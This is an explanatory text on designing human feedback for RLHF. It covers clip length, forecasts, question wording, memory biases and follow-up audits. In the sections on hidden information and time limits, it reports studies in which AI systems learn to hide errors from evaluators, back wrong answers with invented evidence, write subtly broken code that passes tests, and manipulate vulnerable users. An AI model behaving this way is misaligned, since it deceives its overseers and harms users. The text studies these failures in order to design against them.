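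When people rate clips with a thumbs up or down, dividing the run into shorter clips helps a lot. Du and colleagues assume that the chance of a thumbs up follows the same curve as the chance of winning a comparison, but they apply it to one clip's partial return instead of the difference between two clips' partial returns. Suppose good behaviour earns 0.5 points per step and slightly worse behaviour earns 0.4.

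| Clip length | Thumbs up for good behaviour | Thumbs up for slightly worse behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 73% | 69% |
| 10 steps | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 100 steps | practically 100% | practically 100% |

With 100-step clips the evaluator approves of everything, and the agent can't find out which behaviour is better. In the mathematics, this appears as a factor that multiplies the agent's losses:

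e^(H × r / 2m)

H is the length of the run, r is the largest reward possible in one step, and m is the number of clips. For runs of 100 steps and rewards of up to 0.5, the factor is about 1.3 if evaluators judge every step, 12 if they judge ten clips, and 72 billion if they give one verdict on the whole run. Du and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. Shortening clips helps only up to a point, because the minimum loss they derive also grows with the square root of the number of clips. In this example, the minimum loss stops falling when clips are about two steps long.

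The simulations agree with the theory. In a small task with runs of 100 steps, the agent's losses grew very rapidly as the number of clips per run fell from 20 to 1.

With numerical scores, the number of clips hardly matters. If evaluators score more clips, the agent gets more scores, but each covers a smaller part of the run. These two effects cancel out because the agent only needs a good estimate of the run's total score. A single accurate score per run would therefore teach the agent about as much as a score for every step. This would make delayed harms easier to capture, because someone who scores a whole run can take its last step into account.

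Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. In the simulated robot tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when a program supplied the exact total reward for each clip. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in size.

Du and colleagues did not study comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the thumbs-up result applies to them. An evaluator who would approve of both a run worth 50 points and a run worth 40 can still say which is better, so the penalty for long clips should be milder for comparisons.

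In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to tasks with too many situations to learn about one by one, where the agent has to generalise from features that situations share. In their analysis, varying the length of the clips according to what happens in the run gives no substantial benefit, and clips of equal length do best.

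But these analyses assume that the evaluator can judge the partial return of any clip equally well, however short it is and wherever it begins. Du and colleagues suggest dividing a car journey into parts such as crossing an intersection, reversing and parking, because people can concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time. A designer with human evaluators may therefore have good reason to cut between manoeuvres, even if an algorithm would learn as fast from clips of equal length.

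### Trading forecasts for footage

So far, evaluators have judged only what happens inside a clip. If they also consider what comes next, short clips have a further disadvantage, because more of the judgement rests on a forecast. *SP3O* contains a formula for this trade-off. It assumes that evaluators choose by a form of bootstrapped return in which they forecast what the agent will earn if it carries on as it does now. The formula limits how far an estimate of the agent's average total reward can be from the truth:

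error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The letters stand for the following:

- L is the clip length and N is the total number of steps that evaluators watch. A comparison uses up 2L steps, so N steps are enough for N/2L comparisons.
- γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total an agent can earn.
- δ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds the limit. At 0.05, the limit holds 95% of the time.
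- ν is the largest error in the evaluator's forecast.

The first term is the sampling error. It grows with clip length because the same amount of footage gives fewer clips to average over, so a few unusually good or bad ones can skew the result. The second term is what remains of the forecast error. It shrinks with clip length because the forecast starts at the clip's last step, and later outcomes get less weight.

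With a discount factor of 0.9, 10,000 steps of footage, a 5% risk and a forecast error of 2 points, the formula gives these values.

| Clip length | Comparisons | Sampling error | Forecast error | Limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.36 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

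The limit is lowest at 23 or 24 steps, but any length from about 15 to 35 steps is nearly as good. With a quarter of the footage, the best length is about 15 steps, and with four times as much, it is about 31. The accuracy of the evaluator's forecasts affects the best length even more. If the forecasts are never off by more than 0.2 points, the best clip is a single step, because the evaluator gains little from watching what they can already predict. If the forecasts can be off by as much as 10 points, the best length is about 41 steps.

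However, a discount factor of 0.9 is a poor choice for harms as delayed as the server's data loss. At 0.99, the largest possible total rises from 10 to 100, and a forecast error of the same relative size becomes 20 points. With 10,000 steps of footage, the limit is lowest for one-step clips, at about 22 points. There is too little footage to replace the evaluators' forecasts with observation, so the designer might as well rely on them. With 100,000 steps, the best length is about 230 steps and the limit is about 11 points, the same fraction of the maximum as before. In this model, caring about consequences ten times further away requires clips ten times as long and ten times as much footage.

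These numbers are only a rough guide. The formula averages the clips' scores as if evaluators had reported them directly, but evaluators only choose between clips. It also treats the size of the forecast error as fixed, though people may forecast better after watching for longer. And it counts only the steps watched, not the time evaluators need to understand each new clip. If that takes as long as watching ten steps, the best length in the first example rises only to about 25 steps.

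### Testing the trade-off on a simulated robot

The researchers tested the formula's prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, with six footage budgets ranging from one sixteenth to twice the amount used in their main experiments. They averaged the results over 4,000 repetitions. The best clip length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

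This is good evidence that the best length depends on the budget, but it does not test human foresight. A program made the choices, and its "forecast" was the reward that the agent went on to earn in the rest of the recorded run. This forecast still contained some error, because one run can turn out better or worse than average and because the program cut the remainders of both runs to the same length. But a human evaluator may be systematically wrong, for example by assuming that disks never fail. Long clips may also have done worse with small budgets for a reason specific to *SP3O*, which weights each clip by how likely the updated agent would be to take the same actions. Calculating this weight involves multiplying one ratio for every step, which tends to make the weights of long clips erratic.

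The experiments also used far more answers than people could supply. In the main experiments, the program processed 90,000 steps of footage each time the agent's policy changed, and it repeated every comparison 50 times so that the researchers could estimate how much better one clip was than the other. With 50-step clips, that makes 4.5 million answers over the whole of training, compared with the 700 human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for similar robots.

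The same experiments show that it isn't always best to have evaluators judge whole runs. The researchers compared SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with three methods that compare whole runs. When runs were longest, SP3O beat all three methods on each of three simulated robots with at least one of the clip lengths. On one of them, a swimming robot, SP3O improved as runs became longer, while the other three methods got worse. The simulated evaluators of whole runs knew the exact total reward, so they missed no consequences. But each of their choices covered up to 1,000 steps, which makes it hard to tell which step deserves the credit. The methods differ in other ways too, so clip length may not explain the whole gap.

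A test with a language model gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without becoming toxic, and used an automatic toxicity detector as the evaluator. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared whole continuations. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the others more slowly. Cutting the text into sentences loses nothing here, because the detector can score each sentence separately. Comparing single sentences would miss harm that comes from a combination of them, such as a set of instructions in which every line is harmless on its own.

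### Counting the clips that show cause and effect

In the server example, a clip needs at least 36 steps to contain both the deletion at step 5 and the disk failure at step 40. A run of 50 steps contains 15 clips of that length, starting at steps 1 to 15, and only the one that starts at step 5 shows both events.

| Clip length | Possible clips | Show the deletion | Show the deletion and the disk failure | Comparisons per hour |
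|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 5 | 0 | 180 |
| 36 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 38 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| 40 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The minimum length is a bad choice because four of the five 36-step clips that contain the deletion end before the disk fails. An evaluator who judges only what is visible will prefer those four to an uneventful clip. Adding four steps to each clip solves this problem, but evaluators then make about three fewer comparisons an hour.

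The deletion is easier to catch because it happens near the start of the run. If a harmful action is far from both ends of a run, L possible clips of L steps contain it. If the consequence follows d steps later, L − d of those clips also contain the consequence. With a delay of 35 steps, the consequence appears in one in 36 of the 36-step clips that contain the action, and in half of the 70-step clips that do. Clips must be at least twice as long as the delay for at least half of those showing the action to also show the consequence.

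How the designer cuts the runs also matters. *SP3O* divides each run into consecutive clips of equal length with nothing left over, so a 50-step run can only have clips of 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. Only the 50-step clip, which is the whole run, contains both the deletion and the disk failure. A designer who already suspects that deletions are dangerous can instead search the logs for them and start a clip at each one. A 36-step clip will then always show the failure, but this only works for actions that someone has thought to search for.

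Clips that show both the gain and the loss matter because a reward model can't easily learn from separate clips that the loss is bigger. Each run contains only one deletion, so an evaluator who goes by what happens in the clip can weigh the gain against the loss only if the clip shows both.

When a harm builds up over time, a clip has to be long enough to show the whole build-up. In the slow-route example from Knox and colleagues, clips that were one step too short could fail to show which route was better. A designer therefore has to estimate how many steps a harm takes to become serious.

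### A procedure for choosing the length

A designer can combine these results as follows:

1. List the harms that matter. For each, estimate how many steps pass between the action and its first visible consequence, or how many repetitions it takes before the total is serious. Complete logs of past failures are the best source. If the consequence comes after the recording ends, extend the recording first, because no clip length can make up for that.
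2. Ask a few evaluators to judge clips of, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, and time them. The length at which judging time begins to grow in a straight line is the shortest one worth using.
3. Compare this length with the delays. If it is at least twice the longest delay, use it. If somewhat longer clips would be enough, work out how many comparisons the budget allows at that length and whether the reward model can learn from so few.
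4. If the delays are much longer, use two lengths. In the server example, ten hours of an evaluator's time could be divided into eight hours of five-step clips and two hours of whole runs. This gives 1,440 comparisons to teach the reward model what individual events are worth and 36 to show how they add up.
5. Before hiring evaluators, try the candidate lengths in a simulation that contains a harm with a known delay. Let a program make the comparisons, with the number of comparisons that the real budget allows, and measure the total reward of the trained agent over complete runs. The program should judge only what is in the clip or make forecasts with realistic errors. If it knows how each run continues, as in the HalfCheetah test, short clips will look better than they are.

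The pilot in step 2 can also show that clips are too short. One sign is that evaluators take as long over a five-step clip as over a ten-step one, because they spend most of the time working out what is going on. Another is that they often answer "tie" or "can't tell", or disagree with each other about the same pair, and do so less when the clips are longer. The clearest sign is that evaluators change their minds when they see more. To test for this, the designer can show them some of the same pairs again with another 10 or 20 steps added to each clip, and count how often the preferred clip changes. If many choices reverse, the original clips ended too early. If few do, the clips may be long enough, or the consequences may come later than the added steps, so the extension should be at least as long as the longest delay on the designer's list.

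Another sign that clips are too short appears only after the reward model has begun to learn. The designer can add up its step scores over complete runs and ask evaluators to compare a few of those runs in full. If the reward model ranks runs with a late failure above runs without one, and the evaluators rank them the opposite way, the model has probably learned about the gains shown in short clips but not the losses that follow.

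## Choosing what evaluators see and what they are asked

After choosing the clip length, a designer must decide whether evaluators should judge what happened in the clip or the agent's decisions. The information shown with the clip, the wording of the question, the available answers and the time limit can all influence evaluators' judgements.

### Three ways to influence a judgement

The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether a designer can get people to follow the preference model that the reward model assumes. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then judged clips of the delivery van. In each experiment, the researchers steered one group towards partial return (the reward inside the clip) and another towards regret (the value lost compared with the best possible behaviour), and left a control group alone.

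In the first experiment, participants saw numbers next to each clip. The partial-return group saw the van's score. The regret group saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between the two, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these numbers.

In the second experiment, they trained people to calculate the numbers themselves. Participants practised on 18 pairs of clips and were told for 12 of them whether they had chosen correctly. The question they then answered also named the quantity (for example, "which path has the highest score so far?"), so this experiment tests training and wording together.

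In the third experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched the model the researchers were aiming for. The last column compares how often the reward functions learned from the two groups' choices led to near-optimal driving.

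| Change | Target model | People (steered / control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | better |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | better |
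| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | better |

Showing people the numbers and training them both clearly affected their choices. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. In the second and third experiments, the control groups' choices already matched regret about 70% of the time, so they were looking ahead without prompting. Asking about decision-making did not measurably increase this, but asking about immediate outcomes shifted people towards judging only what was in the clip. For a designer worried about delayed harm, avoiding questions about immediate outcomes may therefore matter more than asking about decision-making.

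People also seem to find regret a more natural standard than partial return. Participants trained on regret rated the rule they had learned 6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained on partial return rated theirs 4.2.

The one worse result for the learned reward probably comes from the choice of clips. The partial-return model needs some pairs in which the clips end at different times, and the randomly generated clips rarely showed one van arriving early while the other was still driving. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the partial-return model produced near-optimal driving more often for every group. People can therefore follow the intended model closely and still supply data that lead to the wrong reward.

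### What works when the true reward is unknown

A designer can display a clip's score or opportunity cost only if they know the true reward, in which case they would not need evaluators. The researchers therefore present the first experiment as a proof of concept. Training evaluators and rewording the question are both feasible, although training requires a practice task with known rewards so that people can get feedback.

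Evaluators can practise on a different task from the one they will judge. In a follow-up with ten people per group, participants trained on the delivery van and then judged a spaceship in a world with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over, with an 86% match to that model compared with 60% in the control group. Training on regret did not carry over, and the match was 73% in both the regret and control groups. Participants in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations, and the researchers suspect that learning the method and then a second world tired them out. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but have not tested this. The learned reward improved in both trained groups, even though the regret group's choices were not measurably closer to the regret model.

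Another follow-up added chance to the task through tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, which separates good decisions from good luck. The researchers again asked one group about decision-making. They asked another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly shifted people's choices in the intended direction, and the second significantly shifted them towards the regret model, which was not its target. A designer should therefore pilot a new question rather than assume that people will read it as intended.

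The doubts about the earlier delivery study apply here too. Participants knew how many points each event was worth. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention.

### How people sum up a longer clip

The delivery clips lasted at most three moves, so participants could easily keep the whole clip in mind. With longer clips, evaluators have to judge from memory, and psychologists have found that people don't remember an experience by adding up its moments.

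Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 people chose the longer one, even though it involved more discomfort in total.

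Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. During a colonoscopy, 154 patients reported their pain every minute, and afterwards they rated the total pain. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour, but duration had almost no correlation with the remembered total (0.03), a finding psychologists call duration neglect. The average of the pain at its worst and in the final moments predicted the remembered total much better (0.67), which is known as the peak-end rule. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, had doctors make the end milder for half of the patients by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes. These patients rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with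 4.9 for the others.

These people were rating their own pain, and it is an assumption that evaluators sum up an agent's behaviour in the same way. An evaluator feels nothing while reading a log, and can often go back and read it again. Researchers who simulate evaluators have nevertheless adopted a related idea. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons, note that people may remember the end of a clip best. One of their simulated evaluators therefore gives each step's reward a weight of

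0.9^(number of steps left in the clip)

and prefers the clip with the higher weighted total. In a 25-step clip, the last step has a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.08, and the last six steps account for half of the total weight.

This design is still in use. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, a study of robots that adapt to individual users, Kim and Choi (2026) apply the same weighting to 25-step clips and add random errors and other imperfections. They leave tests with real users to future work.

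Lee and colleagues call this evaluator "myopic", or short-sighted, which could mislead someone interested in delayed harm. It simulates forgetting by giving less weight to rewards earlier in the clip, whereas the usual discount factor gives less weight to later rewards. Neither this evaluator nor the benchmark's perfect evaluator considers what happens after the clip. Good results with this evaluator are therefore no evidence that a training method copes with people who fail to foresee consequences.

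The next table applies three ways of summing up to long clips. The first two clips start when the server agent deletes the backups. One ends when the disk fails, and the other continues for ten quiet steps after that. The last two clips are 50-step runs in which an agent discloses small amounts of private data, with a 1-point penalty for each disclosure. In one run it does this at every step, and in the other only in the second half.

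| How the evaluator sums up | Ends as the disk fails | Ends ten steps later | 25 disclosures | 50 disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | −18 | −18 | −25 | −50 |
| Average of worst and last moment | −20 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted towards the end | −20 | −7 | −9.3 | −9.9 |

If evaluators do sum up in either of these ways, the same failure will look less serious in a clip that ends calmly, so the designer's choice of where to cut affects the judgement. Cumulative harm is a bigger problem. Evaluators would still notice a single disaster, but doubling the number of small disclosures would barely change their judgement, even if the clip were long enough to show the whole build-up. A running count on the screen, such as "disclosures so far: 50", might help by making duration visible at the end, though this is a guess.

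### What evaluators cannot see

Evaluators who remember every step can still misjudge a clip that doesn't show everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that users of ChatGPT rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. They study what happens when training treats these ratings as if the users had seen everything.

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose the agent has to install a second program and succeeds half the time. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt doesn't show in the log.

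| What happens | True points | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | +6 | success message |
| Installation fails, errors visible | −5 | error message |
| Installation fails, errors hidden | −6 | nothing |
| Agent doesn't try | 0 | nothing |

An honest attempt is worth +0.5 points on average, and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But an evaluator who sees an empty log has to guess whether the agent has hidden a failure. If they put the chance at 10%, they will value the log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.6)/2 = +2.7 points, more than an honest attempt, so the agent learns to hide them in training. The agent stops learning this only if evaluators are more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message.

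Making evaluators more suspicious can cause a different problem by teaching the agent to make pointless attempts. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. An honest attempt is then worth −3.9 points on average, so the agent should not try. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure will value the log at −5.4, so the agent scores better by trying.

Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its results look better than they are, and evaluators judge them more favourably. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that a policy trained on such judgements must show at least one of these problems if it is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policies look worse to evaluators. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that evaluators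 choose by the usual formula, applied to what they believe happened. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help.

An agent can turn an immediate harm into a delayed one by hiding errors. The installation has already failed when the evaluator reads the log, but the user finds out only when they need the program.

If the designer knows how evaluators interpret an empty log, the learning system can take this into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and the system found the best action in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the judgements did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how evaluators would value the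 two separately. The simulation supplied each evaluator's beliefs, which the designer of a real system would have to find out.

Showing evaluators more is usually more practical. The designer can use software the agent can't alter to record every command and the state of the machine before and after it. But a complete log may run to thousands of lines, and evaluators may not have time to read it. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise, in which people make many judgements from partial information and a few from complete information.

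### Judging against the clock

Evaluators with full access to the evidence may still approve bad work if they have only a few minutes to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with a language model that answered questions about long texts and another that wrote programs. They compared people's verdicts on each model's work before and after RLHF.

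For the reading task, 35 evaluators had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the text in front of them. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take a typical reader about 15 minutes. For the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers already knew the right answers.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar answers and once with one built from general chatbot comparisons. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

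| Task | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts before → after | Wrong answers accepted before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The programming model wrote partly wrong code that was harder to read and still passed all the evaluators' tests.

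The programming result is closest to a delayed harm. The fault is in the code from the start but appears only on inputs that evaluators don't try, so users may discover it much later. The model learned to write such programs because nothing in its training rewarded it for passing the harder tests.

Both models were small and date from 2023, so these percentages are not estimates for current systems. The table also doesn't show how much extra time would have helped, because evaluators had the same limit before and after training. Extra time alone may not be enough. The similar judgements behind the first reward model came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on them still became better at getting wrong answers accepted.

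### Setting up the rating screen

A designer can work through the remaining choices in the order in which an evaluator meets them.

Evaluators need some context from before the clip. For a server log, this could be the agent's task, its permissions, and whether other copies of the data exist. An evaluator who doesn't know whether there are other copies can't tell a routine clean-up from a serious mistake. If both clips in a pair start from the same situation, one description covers both. This recommendation rests on judgement alone. Participants in the delivery experiments had plenty of context, but the researchers did not vary the amount.

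The designer then has to decide whether to add a forecast or a summary of what follows the clip. The only direct evidence is the first delivery experiment, in which the regret group saw the best score still possible after the clip, and their choices matched the regret model 76% of the time instead of 56%. But this forecast was always right because it came from the true reward and a fully known map. A forecast for a real system could be wrong, and evaluators may trust it anyway. The agent may also fall short of the best possible outcome, so it is probably better, though this is again a judgement, to describe what this agent usually does next and how often things go wrong, for example "in 40 of the last 50 runs, the agent made no new backup". Showing evaluators simulated consequences changes their task from forecasting to judging in hindsight.

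The wording of the question should match the preference model the designer plans to fit. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" suits a regret model, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" suits a partial return model. The evidence is experimental but thin, with nine or ten people per group. If harms may appear after the clip, it is safer to avoid questions or instructions that confine people to what they can see. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also suggests collecting both kinds of answer as separate datasets, though the experiments did not test this combination. In the server example, answers about outcomes would show how bad it is to lose data, and answers about decisions would show that deleting the backups was a mistake.

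Evaluators should also be able to answer that they cannot tell. In the delivery experiments, untrained participants gave this answer for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for those trained on partial return and 9 for those trained on regret. Simulations suggest that forcing a choice wastes information. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better results from evaluators who declared close pairs equal, or skipped pairs in which neither clip was good enough, than from evaluators who always picked the clip with the higher score.

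But their rule for skipping pairs would work poorly for detecting harm, because it discards a pair if neither clip's total reaches a minimum. With any minimum above zero, it would discard a comparison between a clip with lost data (−20) and an uneventful one (0), which is the kind of comparison the reward model needs. The screen should therefore offer separate answers for "equally good", "equally bad" and "the clip doesn't show what I need to know". The designer can treat the first two as ties. The third is a reason to fetch the full record and ask again, because discarding those pairs would remove the cases in which an agent may be hiding something. Separating these answers is a matter of judgement, and no experiment described here tests it.

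Payment can undo the benefit of offering a "cannot tell" answer. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged uncertainty in the programming task by paying $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, compared with $2 for admitting doubt. A designer who wants evaluators to report uncertainty honestly has to pay enough for "unsure" that they would not earn more by guessing.

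Finally, the time limit should depend on how long it takes to check the work, which can be much longer than it takes to form an impression. The reading and programming results show that a few minutes can be too little, but they don't establish how much time is enough. The designer can test a limit by applying it to some evaluators and letting others take as long as they want on the same pairs. If the verdicts differ, the limit is too short. If they agree, the limit may be long enough, or there may be a problem that evaluators couldn't find in the clip however long they had.

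## Checking ratings against what happens later

To find a problem that the clip doesn't show, the designer has to wait to see what happens. This kind of audit compares the ratings people gave at the time with what happened days or months later.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises people on disputes with neighbours, landlords and employers. Users can end a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The company has trained a new version on these ratings and wants to know whether its advice is better. It could proceed as follows:

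1. Name the late outcome before collecting any data. Here it is whether the dispute has got worse 30 days after the conversation, by the user's own account. For the server agent, it could be whether the owner can still restore the data three months after the agent's last job.
2. Ask a random sample of users for an immediate rating. Optional thumbs come from whoever chooses to click. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied users click but only 1% of dissatisfied ones. Then 75% of the thumbs point up. If a friendlier version gets 6% of satisfied users to click, the figure rises to 86%, though nobody is more satisfied than before.
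3. Follow up these users whatever rating they gave, with their permission. This should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, because the harm may be why they left. A company that waits for complaints will miss users who never connect the bad outcome with the advice.
4. Assign users to the old or the new version at random, and run both versions over the same weeks. Otherwise a difference in outcomes may come from a difference in users.
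5. Compare ratings and outcomes across the two versions, and look for ratings that rise while outcomes get worse.

The table shows what the company might find. The numbers are made up.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations followed up | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs up | 420 (70%) | 480 (80%) |
| Dispute worse after 30 days | 30 (5%) | 54 (9%) |
| Dispute worse, among thumbs up | 14 of 420 (3.3%) | 36 of 480 (7.5%) |
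| Dispute worse, among thumbs down | 16 of 180 (8.9%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |

The new version gets more approval but does more harm. The difference in harm is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in a real experiment, where ratings rose while shoppers' outcomes worsened.

The last two rows show why the company has to compare versions. Within each version, a thumbs up is a good sign, because satisfied users' disputes got worse at most about half as often as other users' did. But ratings can distinguish good conversations from bad ones within a version and still mislead about which version is better. Someone who checked only the old version could reasonably make the mistake of concluding that more thumbs up would mean less harm.

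Another possible explanation for the result is that users knew what they were choosing. Someone may want to stand up to a landlord even if the dispute gets worse. The company can check this by asking users in the same follow-up whether they would want the same advice again. If most people whose disputes got worse say yes, the company may have picked the wrong outcome in step 1.

### How many people to follow up

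Suppose the harm occurs in 1 of 200 conversations. The chance of finding no cases in 600 follow-ups is (199/200)⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. With 300 follow-ups, it is only 78%. As a rule of thumb, the number of follow-ups needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the harm rate.

One case shows that the harm exists, but the company needs far more follow-ups to find out whether a new version has made it more common. The last column gives the number needed to detect a doubling of the harm rate 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

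| Harm rate in the old version | Follow-ups for a 95% chance of one case | Follow-ups per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 430 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 3,900 | 31,000 |

These are numbers of answers, and many people will not answer. If non-response has nothing to do with harm, the company can make up for it by contacting more people. If harmed users are harder to reach, the company also needs more answers. Suppose half of the unharmed users answer but only a quarter of the harmed ones. A harm that affects 1 in 200 users then appears in only about 1 in 400 answers, so the company needs about 1,200 answers and must contact about 2,400 people to get them.

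Harm may also be concentrated in a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is an early demonstration with simulated users. Language models trained to get positive feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

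If 2% of users were vulnerable and a quarter of them came to harm, harm to this group alone would affect 1 in 200 users overall. A random sample of 600 users would include about 12 vulnerable ones, of whom about 3 would be harmed, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of harm. If the company could tell in advance who was vulnerable, following up 11 of those users would give the same chance. It therefore makes sense to group users or topics by risk and sample randomly within each group, taking more from the riskier ones. To estimate the overall harm rate, the company then has to weight each group by its share of all users.

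### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company can delay a new version for 30 days to measure an outcome, but it will rarely wait two years. Economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index, a way to estimate late effects sooner. It uses past data to estimate how early measures relate to the late outcome, then applies this relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

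Let S stand for the early measures, such as ratings, X for what the company knew about users beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. The index for a user is the average late outcome among past users with the same early measures and background:

index(s, x) = average of Y among past users with S = s and X = x

If a company assigns users to versions at random, the estimated late effect of the new version is

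average index under the new version − average index under the old version

In the made-up audit, suppose the company has 30-day outcomes only for the old version and uses thumbs ratings as its only early measure. The index is then 3.3% for a thumbs up and 8.9% for a thumbs down. The new version gets 80% thumbs up, so its average index is 0.8 × 3.3% + 0.2 × 8.9% = 4.4%. This is lower than the old version's 5%, so the company would expect slightly less harm, but the actual rate rises to 9%.

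The method depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally:

1. Within the experiment, nothing affects both which version users get and how they fare, once the analysis allows for their background. Random assignment ensures this.
2. Once we know a user's early measures and background, knowing which version they used tells us nothing more about the late outcome. This is the surrogacy assumption.
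3. The early measures and background predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data as in the experiment.

The prediction fails in the example because surrogacy does not hold. Among users who gave a thumbs up, 3.3% were harmed under the old version and 7.5% under the new one, so the chance of harm depends on the version even when the rating is the same.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail. In the first, the new version affects the late outcome in a way the early measures don't capture, for example by giving bad advice that users don't recognise as bad. Adding more early measures makes this less likely. In the second, something unrecorded influences both the early measure and the late outcome. For example, people with minor disputes may give higher ratings and also be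 more likely to see the dispute resolved, whatever the chatbot tells them. Estimates from past data of how much a higher rating improves the late outcome would then be too high. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

Training on the early measure makes both problems more likely. In the past data, people mostly gave a thumbs up for ordinary reasons, such as clear or correct advice. Reinforcement learning favours any reply that raises ratings, including flattery and false confidence, which may have been rare before. The relationship between ratings and outcomes was measured on a system trained less hard to get good ratings, so it may not hold for the new one. For example, training Wen and colleagues' reading model increased evaluators' approval of its answers but hardly made more of them correct. So a company that trains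 on a surrogate index has to follow up users of the trained system before relying on the index again.

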